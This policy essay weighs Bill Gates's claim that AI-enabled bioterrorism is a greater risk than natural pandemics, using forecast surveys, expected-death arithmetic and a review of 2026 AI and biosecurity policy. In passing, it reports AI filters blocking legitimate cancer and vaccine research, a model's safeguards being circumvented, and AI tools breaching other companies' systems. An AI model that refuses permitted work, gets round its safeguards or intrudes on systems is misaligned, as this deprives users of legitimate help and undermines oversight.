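In January 2025, Gates put the chance of a natural pandemic at 10 to 15% over four years. Most forecasts of attacks cover a single year. If the risk is the same each year, his estimate is equivalent to an annual chance of 2.6% (1 − 0.90^(1/4)) to 4.0% (1 − 0.85^(1/4)).

These odds imply a 48 to 64% chance of a pandemic over 25 years, which fits his remark the previous September, also reported by Dyos, that another was likely in that time. They are also in line with other estimates. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5 to 25% chance over five years, or 1.0 to 5.6% a year, and the historical and simulated rates are similar.

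### What forecasters expect from people

The best-known estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic come from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

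The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if governments and companies adopted strong safeguards. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, these included making DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders and keeping the leading models closed, so the 0.4% estimate offers little reassurance about the "open source AI tools" in Gates's sentence.

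OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most of the experts had thought AI would not do so until after 2030. Taken literally, that raises the median forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%.

But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about the Active Site laboratory trial, the median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the o3 result was already public and the survey used a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. After learning that AI had barely helped the novices, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast, nine raised it and the rest left it unchanged. The new median was 0.2%.

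So experts said they would put the risk at 1.5% in a situation that has since come about, but once it had, forecasters' estimate was closer to 0.2%. The experts were probably imagining AI that was more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be. Parry's group found that estimates would rise if AI helped novices more in the laboratory. The median was 0.7% if a quarter of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI.

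The forecasts behind these medians also varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

### How much deadlier an attack would have to be

Someone who ranks risks by expected deaths multiplies two numbers:

expected deaths per year = chance per year × average deaths when it happens

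An attack that is half as likely as a natural pandemic is then the greater risk if it would kill more than twice as many people. If the chance of an attack is 1.5% a year, it would have to kill more than about 1.7 times as many people as a natural pandemic (2.6 ÷ 1.5) on Gates's lower odds for a natural pandemic, or 2.7 times as many (4.0 ÷ 1.5) on his higher odds. The table repeats this calculation for other probabilities. Its last column assumes that the average natural pandemic kills 22 million people, WHO's estimate of excess deaths from COVID-19.

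| Chance of an attack per year | Basis | Times deadlier the attack must be | Average deaths needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Parry and colleagues, after the laboratory trial | 13–20 | 290–440 million |
| 0.3% | Williams and colleagues, no special assumption about AI | 9–13 | 190–290 million |
| 1.5% | Williams and colleagues, AI matches top virologists | 1.7–2.7 | 38–59 million |
| 5% | Invented, as a pessimistic case | 0.5–0.8 | 11–18 million |

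At 5% a year, an attack is also more likely than a natural pandemic, so the ranking holds even if the attack is somewhat less deadly. At 0.2%, it holds only if the average attack kills hundreds of millions of people. Gates mentioned that toll to Ezra Klein in September, so his statements are at least consistent. But he was describing what AI could help a terrorist do, which is closer to a worst case than to an average. An attack that killed just over 100,000 people would also count in the surveys, and it would lower the average considerably.

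*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts the chance that an individual or very small group will succeed in starting an epidemic at 0.15% a year. That would rise to 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took countermeasures. The paper's central estimate of deaths in such an epidemic is 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

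Righetti's simulations gave about 14,000 expected deaths a year with AI coaching, or 50,000 if AI also helped to find new viruses. Multiplying Gates's odds for a natural pandemic by 22 million deaths gives 570,000 to 880,000 expected deaths a year. Even Righetti's higher figure is less than a tenth of that. The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work were a little less worried about AI coaching than he was, with medians of 0.6% a year and 8,000 expected deaths.

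Righetti's estimates are uncertain enough that Gates could still be right. The top of his range for the case with new viruses is 984,000 deaths a year, slightly above the figure for natural pandemics. He also left out larger organisations, such as a group like Aum Shinrikyo. But at his central estimates, Gates's ranking would hold only if those organisations posed more than ten times the risk that lone attackers do.

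### Asking the same people about both risks

Gates's odds for one disaster are hard to compare with other people's odds for another, since a generally pessimistic forecaster would give higher numbers for both. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided this problem by having the same people forecast many dangers. Between June and October 2022, 169 participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, though only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk.

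Two of the questions were about a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, one question for genetically engineered pathogens and one for all others. That is about 80 million people, a disaster on the scale of 1918, and COVID-19 would not have come close to counting. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, converted the median answers into annual chances:

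| Forecasters | Period | Engineered | Not engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2023–2030 | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Superforecasters | 2030–2050 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Biological risk experts | 2023–2030 | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| Biological risk experts | 2030–2050 | 0.35% | 0.21% |

Before ChatGPT existed, the experts already thought a pandemic this large was more likely to be engineered than natural. The superforecasters thought a natural one was nearly twice as likely as an engineered one this decade, and that the two would then become equally likely. Clancy warns that most of the changes over time are smaller than the noise in the answers.

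The experts' forecasts support Gates more strongly for worse disasters. Their median probability that a pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 was 3% for an engineered one and 0.85% for a natural one. For human extinction, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. Superforecasters thought a natural pathogen slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill at least 10% of humanity (1% against 0.8%), and thought extinction from either extremely unlikely. If the experts are right, engineered diseases have a much longer tail of terrible outcomes, as the break-even calculation requires. But only seven of them answered the final round of these questions, and some of the tournament's experts were included because they already worked on existential risk.

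The experts' ranking also depends on how much they discounted natural pandemics. The teams mostly started from a historical rate of 0.3 to 0.35% a year for a disease that kills 1% of humanity, then lowered it because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. Without that discount, the experts' numbers would make a natural pandemic of this size more likely than an engineered one this decade. Modern medicine should help against an engineered virus too, though perhaps less.

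The tournament's results so far don't show which group to trust. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions that came due. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, people who did well on those questions were as worried about the long run as people who did badly.

### Definitions that don't match

The survey figures are for a different event from the one Gates describes, and the most important differences make his ranking harder to defend.

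Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as "human-caused", and the phrase covers attacks by governments as well. Gates wrote only about non-government groups that use open AI tools. The tournament gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it had separate questions on attacks that kill at least 100,000 people. The median superforecaster expected 0.15 such attacks by states before 2050 and 0.038 by anyone else, so non-state groups accounted for about a fifth. (The median expert expected none from either, which is hard to square with the experts' high odds for engineered pandemics.)

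A fifth of 1.5% is 0.3%, which still includes accidents and attacks that don't involve open models. At 0.3%, the attack would have to be 9 to 13 times deadlier than a natural pandemic, instead of 1.7 to 2.7 times. But the one-fifth figure dates from 2022, and it is now too low if AI helps small groups more than it helps governments.

The thresholds also differ. If Gates's odds were for a pandemic like COVID-19, the yearly chance of a natural outbreak that kills 100,000 people is higher than his 2.6 to 4.0%, and in a fair comparison at that threshold the natural risk would be even larger by comparison.

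On the other hand, the surveys leave out smaller attacks and attacks using diseases that don't spread between people, such as anthrax. Gates's term "bioterrorism weapon" could cover both. Counting them would raise the estimated chance of an attack but add few expected deaths.

Official rankings can understate the likelihood of an attack relative to a pandemic. *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), from BCI, an institute for people who plan for business disruption, notes that Britain's risk register ranked a pandemic as the most likely catastrophic risk, ahead of large chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. But the British government assesses the likelihood of natural hazards over five years and malicious ones over two, so the two aren't directly comparable. An attack with a 5% chance over two years has about a 12% chance over five.

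### More probable, or worse if it happens

NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that an engineered agent could be as damaging as COVID-19 "or potentially much worse". That is a claim about severity, and it would be just as true if the chance of such an attack were one in a million. Using it to support Gates's ranking would require a separate estimate of how likely an attack is.

Mixing up attacks of different sizes can also make bioterrorism look worse than the forecasts support. The tournament's superforecasters expected one biological attack by a non-state group to kill at least 1,000 people before 2050, and the experts expected two. That is roughly 4% and 7% a year, at least as high as Gates's odds for a natural pandemic. Someone could cite these forecasts to say that bioterrorism is the more likely event, then cite another source to say that it could kill hundreds of millions.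 Each statement is defensible, but the first is about an attack perhaps a hundred thousand times smaller than the second.

A sound comparison uses an annual chance and an average death toll for each disaster, with both numbers describing the same event. In August, Gates said the risk of bioterrorism is about 50 times that of a natural pandemic. He can't have meant 50 times as likely, at least not on his 2025 odds, because 50 times a 2.6% annual chance of a natural pandemic is 130%. If he meant 50 times the expected deaths, and the annual chance of an attack is 1.5%, the average attack would have to kill about 1.9 to 2.9 billion people. Even at 13% a year, the top of Righetti's range for lone attackers with AI coaching, it would have to kill 220 to 340 million.

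### Why the surveys could be too low or too high

The best reason to think forecasters' estimates are too low is that they have underestimated AI's progress before. On average, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results AI later achieved on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, and the experts gave 24.6%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

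The surveys on biology also predate the models that worried Anthropic in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, conducted in May and June of that year, which had no separate question about biological weapons. The median AI expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2030 if progress was slow, and 1% if it was rapid. AI has progressed quickly since then, so the second number looks more relevant, but it covers every way AI could cause such a catastrophe.

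Another reason is that expected deaths depend on the average of the plausible probabilities, and a few high ones pull that average above the median. If the lower quartile, median and upper quartile in Parry's first round (0.005%, 0.3% and 1%) are equally likely to be right, the chance to use is their average, about 0.44%, rather than the median of 0.3%.

However, the same kinds of forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. They seem to underestimate how well AI does on tests but overestimate what people can do with its help, and an attack depends more on what people can do. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research and found it immature and often speculative. Experts on terrorism have also raised false alarms before. Righetti notes that in a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical,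 biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq did add chlorine to some truck bombs in that time, but no terrorist caused mass deaths with a disease.

The people who answer such surveys may also be unusually worried. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that Williams and colleagues invited about 1,500 experts to a survey expected to take 5 to 15 hours, and only 46 finished. Someone who thinks the subject is overblown is unlikely to give up that much time. The same post describes a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of the 25 invited biosecurity specialists took part. They were very concerned about engineered pathogens but slightly more concerned about natural ones, the opposite of Gates's order, though this sample is also too small to settle the question.

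The selection problem and the laboratory trial seem to be stronger reasons to lower the 0.3% estimate than the old AI forecasts are to raise it, though models have improved since the trial. Gates would be right that an attack is the more probable disaster only if the 0.3% were too low by a factor of about nine, or the newer 0.2% by a factor of 13. An error that large is possible when forecasters disagree by a factor of 200. He could be right about expected deaths with a much smaller error, provided that engineered diseases are deadlier than natural ones by as much as the tournament's few biology experts believed.

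## Deciding what to do while the risk is still uncertain

A government can act before it knows whether Gates is right. Preparations that work against any outbreak are worth funding even if AI never helps a terrorist, and screening orders for custom DNA is probably worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely. The case for restricting open-weight models is less clear, because restrictions would burden legitimate users more and would be hard to enforce. By December 2026, the United States had focused its new AI testing scheme on hacking rather than biology, and had cut vaccine research that would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

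### The insurance rule

People insure their houses without expecting a fire. The same reasoning tells a government when to act on a warning that it only half believes:

cost per year < chance per year × harm if it happens × share of the harm prevented

DNA screening makes a good example. After the Active Site laboratory trial, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.2% a year, and the survey's definition included outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage. If screening would prevent a tenth of that damage on average (an invented figure), it is worth paying up to:

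0.002 × $1 trillion × 0.1 = $200 million a year

Doubt lowers the amount worth spending, but a minister who thinks there is a 50% chance that the forecasters are right, and no risk if they are wrong, should still pay up to $100 million.

These inputs are rough. The 0.2% includes accidents and attacks by governments, so it is too high for the non-government groups in Gates's sentence. But $1 trillion is low for a bad epidemic, since COVID-19 cost nearly 14 times as much in lost output, and the estimate leaves out the value of lives lost.

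The same calculation for faster vaccines gives a much larger budget. Gates's lower estimate for a natural pandemic is 2.6% a year, so the chance of a natural pandemic or an attack is about 2.8%. If faster vaccines prevented a tenth of $1 trillion in damage, they would be worth $2.8 billion a year. Even with no risk of an attack, they would be worth $2.6 billion. A government can therefore decide how much to spend on vaccines without a firm view about AI.

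The rule oversimplifies by treating every decision as now or never. Waiting for better evidence is sensible when a government can easily change course later. A company can loosen a filter next month, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. That is a reason to be more careful before releasing such models, though it does not help with those already released.

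### Which measures depend on the AI threat

The table sorts the main measures by the kinds of outbreak they would help with.

| Measure | Natural outbreak | Attack without AI | Attack with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance for new diseases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fast vaccine development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air | Yes, if it spreads through the air | Same | Same |
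| Screening of DNA orders | No | Yes, if the attacker buys DNA | Same |
| Access controls on closed AI models | No | No | Yes, if the attacker uses one |
| Limits on releasing open-weight models | No | No | Yes, if they come before the release |

Surveillance would work best against unfamiliar germs if laboratories stopped looking only for known ones. Most tests detect a particular virus. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an airport, so it can reveal a virus that nobody has seen before, whether it came from a bat or a laboratory. However, a new virus is hard to spot this way until a fair number of people have caught it.

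An attacker might alter a virus to escape an existing vaccine, so being able to produce a new vaccine quickly is more valuable than having a stockpile of old ones. The protection from masks and clean air doesn't depend on the virus's genes. A good respirator blocks particles on the first day of an outbreak, before anyone knows what the disease is. Better ventilation and filters also reduce colds and flu every winter, so a school or hospital recovers some of its spending even if no pandemic comes. Masks and cleaner air wouldn't stop a disease that spreads through food or water.

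DNA screening could stop a plotter even if they designed the sequence with a textbook instead of AI. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and a company that screens compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Screening's main weakness is that a plotter can look for a company that doesn't do it, so it works much better as a legal requirement than as a voluntary practice.

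The last two measures in the table are useful only if AI gives attackers real help. They are also the ones Gates has talked about most in 2026.

### What Gates proposes

Gates's August essay is mostly about institutions. *Guest essay*, an abridged version, calls "creating a domestic and international framework" for AI the highest priority. Gates wants each country to have a body that can set AI policy across government departments. He also wants an international organisation, which GeekWire reported he would model on nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. He expects all this to take years, and wants the countries that host the leading developers to start meeting now. He said he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide but, according to Axios, added, "I don't think that's going to happen."

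He was more specific about biology in interviews. He told GeekWire that monitoring should be compulsory for any model that can design new molecules, with rules to stop a company from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. He thought this was "kind of like common sense" and complained that nobody had specifically proposed it. He also told Weise that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of such systems.

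In September he explained how this could apply to open models. They could stay free and users could still customise them, Constantin reported, but they would have to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place.

The December letter turns some of these ideas into requests to a legislature. Gates, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, sets out seven steps that Congress could begin in January, which he presents as an agenda for its first 100 days. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, lists them in his order, and three bear on biological weapons:

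- Step 3 is a single office in the executive branch to direct AI policy across agencies.
- Step 5 covers the most powerful models. Companies would share safety evaluations with the government before release and report serious incidents, and regulators would have the power to enforce restrictions.
- Step 7 is stronger defences against cyber and biological attacks, with an early warning system based on AI.

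The other four cover using AI in Congress and public services, preparing for job losses, and protecting children from AI companions. Step 5 also includes the ban on releasing "sufficiently powerful" models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. Together with his September remarks, the ban amounts to a threshold above which a model could run only where someone is monitoring it. Developers could still publish less powerful models freely.

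In 2015, four of Gates's five requests were for ways to respond once a disease was spreading. Most of what he now asks for on AI is meant to stop an attack before it starts. Only step 7, better biological defences, clearly belongs with the 2015 requests. By the insurance rule it is the easiest of the three to justify, because those defences would also help against a natural pandemic.

The threshold is the hardest part to write into law. The usual measure is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Tech Policy Press accepts compute as a first screen but not as a definition of risk. Developers can stay just under the threshold, get better models from the same compute as methods improve, or add dangerous abilities later with cheap extra training. It recommends combining compute with tests of what a model can do and a review of how the developer plans to release it.

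A compute threshold would miss some of the biology models that matter most. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on genomes and published the model with its weights in 2025. Training took roughly a fifth of the computing power at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Gates's wording, about models that can design new molecules, would cover Evo 2, but it would also cover many tools that academics use to look for drugs.

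### The case against restricting models

In September, Ezra Klein raised with Gates the objection that product liability and the companies' own interests are enough to keep AI safe. Klein described this as the governing view in Washington, held by President Trump, his adviser David Sacks and, to a degree, Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia.

There are some good reasons to leave safeguards to the AI companies. A company whose product helped start an epidemic would face ruinous lawsuits and probably go out of business. Its staff also know its models far better than any official does. And there is some evidence that companies will act voluntarily, since Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 without a law requiring it.

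Gates replied that drugs, aircraft and cars all face safety rules as well as lawsuits. "You can't rely on the industry to self-regulate here," he told Klein.

He could have added that liability works badly for this kind of harm. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one. Liability works worst for open-weight models. If a terrorist used a downloaded copy, there might be no record of what the model contributed, and the developer might be in a country where the victims could not sue.

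#### Research and competition

Open-weight models have benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can examine its weights to learn how it works, which they can't do with a closed model, and small companies can build on it without depending on a competitor. OpenAI, which sells closed models but has also released open ones, argues that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". It says open models are useful for cybersecurity and for customers who need to keep data in a particular place, and that most of them compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier.

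Gates answers that open models could remain free and adaptable on monitored platforms. That would keep the price low but would not preserve privacy. The hospital wants the model on its own machines so that no outsider can monitor its use, and a researcher who studies how safeguards fail has to be able to remove them.

OpenAI's last point, however, helps Gates's case more than it hurts it, because if most open models are well behind the frontier, a ban on only the most dangerous ones would not affect most of them. But open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, so any threshold based on what the best closed models can do today would fairly soon start to cover ordinary open models.

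#### China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which both publish strong open-weight models. A terrorist who couldn't get an American model could download a Chinese one, and American companies could lose customers to Chinese rivals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) made a similar point about the limits the Trump administration placed on American models in June, and argued that they threatened to slow innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory".

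This objection weakens Gates's plan the most, and he partly concedes it. He told Axios that geopolitics makes coordinated action exceptionally difficult, but he still proposes to negotiate. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now*, reports that Gates wants the United States to cooperate with China on cyber and biological risks, and to make progress by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027. China does not belong to the G7, so the date could at most put pressure on the United States. But the Chinese government has its own reason to want such a limit, because an epidemic that a small group started anywhere could soon reach China.

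If the negotiations fail, the insurance rule fairly clearly favors vaccines and respirators over a ban that covers only American models. Such a ban would prevent a smaller share of the harm than an international one, yet American users would lose as much. Vaccines and respirators would work equally well whichever country's model an attacker had used.

#### Filters that block legitimate work

Gates himself made the last objection when he complained about how Anthropic's filters handle questions on cancer. Vaccine designers and attackers can use the same knowledge, and a filter can't tell them apart from the question alone. If filters slow the development of vaccines and tests, more people will die in the next natural pandemic, and those additional deaths belong on the left-hand side of the rule.

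He didn't withdraw his support for safeguards, and the two positions are compatible. One way to reconcile them is for a company to check who its users are and lift the filter for, say, a biologist at a known institution. But the cases that Anthropic described in September show that a credible institution doesn't guarantee that the work is harmless. A student or an independent researcher may also struggle to qualify.

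### What governments had done by December 2026

#### The American testing framework

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. In its opening lines, he credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test and a voluntary framework, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The test measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and a model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order does not publicly define that term.

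The test did not cover biology. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) had already proposed adding, at a minimum, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, while calling the focus on cybersecurity "warranted and timely".

The agencies met their deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the hacking tests were ready, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. But the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still secret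 on 10 September.

Gates thinks the framework is too weak, and told GeekWire that "the whole thing seems so empty to me." He asked what level of ability the tests look for and what happens to a model that reaches it.

Other critics think the government has taken too much power. On 12 June, ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable from the public until July. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model widely only after the administration approved. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is now voluntary "in name only" and that a president could use it to reward friends and punish enemies. The free-market James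 Madison Institute had also predicted that any regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power". The institute preferred the existing arrangement, in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models that companies choose to submit.

Both complaints can be true, because the framework has no public threshold or stated penalty, as Gates says, and the government has used other powers without an agreed standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the June decision as entirely arbitrary and apparently prompted by an Amazon report that someone had got around the model's safeguards.

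A compulsory system would need a new law, or at least a plausible basis in an existing one. Without that, courts would probably stop any attempt at licensing, according to Just Security. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a bill under which private verifiers would check the most powerful models and report to the Commerce Department's testing centre at least twice a year. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill, an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous. The piece also concedes that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, a problem that applies equally to Gates's plan.

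#### European powers

The European Union has come closest to what Gates wants. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict the model's sale in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to assess whether their most powerful models could help people make biological weapons.

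Developers of open-weight models get some exemptions, but not for models that pose a systemic risk. But the Act doesn't ban open release, and the Commission's main power over a developer outside Europe is to keep it out of the European market, which wouldn't stop people from downloading the model. A specialised model such as Evo 2 may not even count as general-purpose.

#### DNA orders

American policy on DNA screening weakened before it began to recover. Rules that the Biden administration issued in 2024 would have required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement.

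In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders and customers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had written to Congress about such safeguards, while the bill was moving slowly. AI companies give up little by supporting a rule that binds another industry, but they are right that it would help, because screening works the same way whether a plotter uses a closed AI model, an open one or none. The European Commission proposed its own screening rules in December 2025.

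#### Pandemic preparedness

In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, after more than three years of negotiation. To avoid a repeat of the 2021 shortages, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a fifth of their vaccines, drugs and tests in a pandemic, and donate at least half of that share. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have agreed on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous germs, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

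The United States took no part in the final agreement, and it left WHO in January 2026. The Trump administration had already closed USAID, the agency that paid for much of the disease surveillance in poor countries. Congress had created a pandemic preparedness office in the White House, but it had almost no staff by mid-2025.

The cuts to vaccine research are the hardest to defend under the insurance rule. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on messenger RNA vaccines worth nearly $500 million, saying the vaccines protect poorly against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. The vaccines were much less effective at preventing COVID-19 infections than deaths. But no other proven kind of vaccine is as quick to redesign for a new virus, and faster vaccines have the best supporting evidence of anything on Gates's 2015 list. The department had also cancelled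 Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine. CEPI later offered up to $54 million to pay for that vaccine's final trial.

### Four signs that a government has heeded a warning

The more useful signs that a government has taken a warning seriously are a budget, a deadline, a named official who will take the blame for failure, and a test that the preparations could fail. Speeches and summits are weak evidence that it has.

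| Sign | After the 2015 talk | AI and biology by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | WHO for emergencies and CEPI for vaccines; nobody for the reserve corps | The European Commission in Europe; in the United States, a testing centre that cannot restrict models |
| Budget | $460 million to start CEPI; little for most of the rest | No large new fund, and cuts to American vaccine research |
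| Deadline | Voluntary targets with no penalty | August 2026 for European enforcement; 60 days in the United States, but for hacking |
| Test | Outside evaluations and exercises, often with little follow-up | Companies' own assessments and voluntary government tests |

Of Gates's five requests, vaccine research came closest to having all four signs after 2015, and it also produced the most by 2020. The medical reserve corps had none of them on the scale Gates wanted. Five requests are too few to prove that the signs predict success, but the pattern makes sense because work that nobody is responsible for is easy to drop.

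By these signs, governments have responded to AI faster than they responded to the 2015 talk, but mainly to the threat of hacking. On biology, Europe has made someone responsible and set a date, while the United States has neither a law nor a public standard. Gates has become more practical. In 2015 he addressed a general audience and named no budget or deadline. In his December letter, he asks a specific legislature to start on specific steps within 100 days, including one that would put someone in charge.

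The usual mistake at this stage is to wait for the event that would prove the warning right, as most governments did in February 2020. A good way to spot this mistake is to ask doubters what evidence, short of an attack, would persuade them to act, because anyone who can't name any is waiting for the attack. Reasonable answers include a laboratory trial in which novices succeed with an open-weight model, or a plot that the police break up.

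Waiting has done less harm with hacking. The American tests came after a model had shown obvious hacking skills and after a series of real break-ins, but people can repair the damage from most break-ins. Gates told an Axios audience in December that he expects significant cyberattacks every week in the coming years and hopes they will make the country "wake up". With bioterrorism, there may be no smaller attacks to serve as warnings, because the first successful attack with a contagious disease could cause a pandemic.
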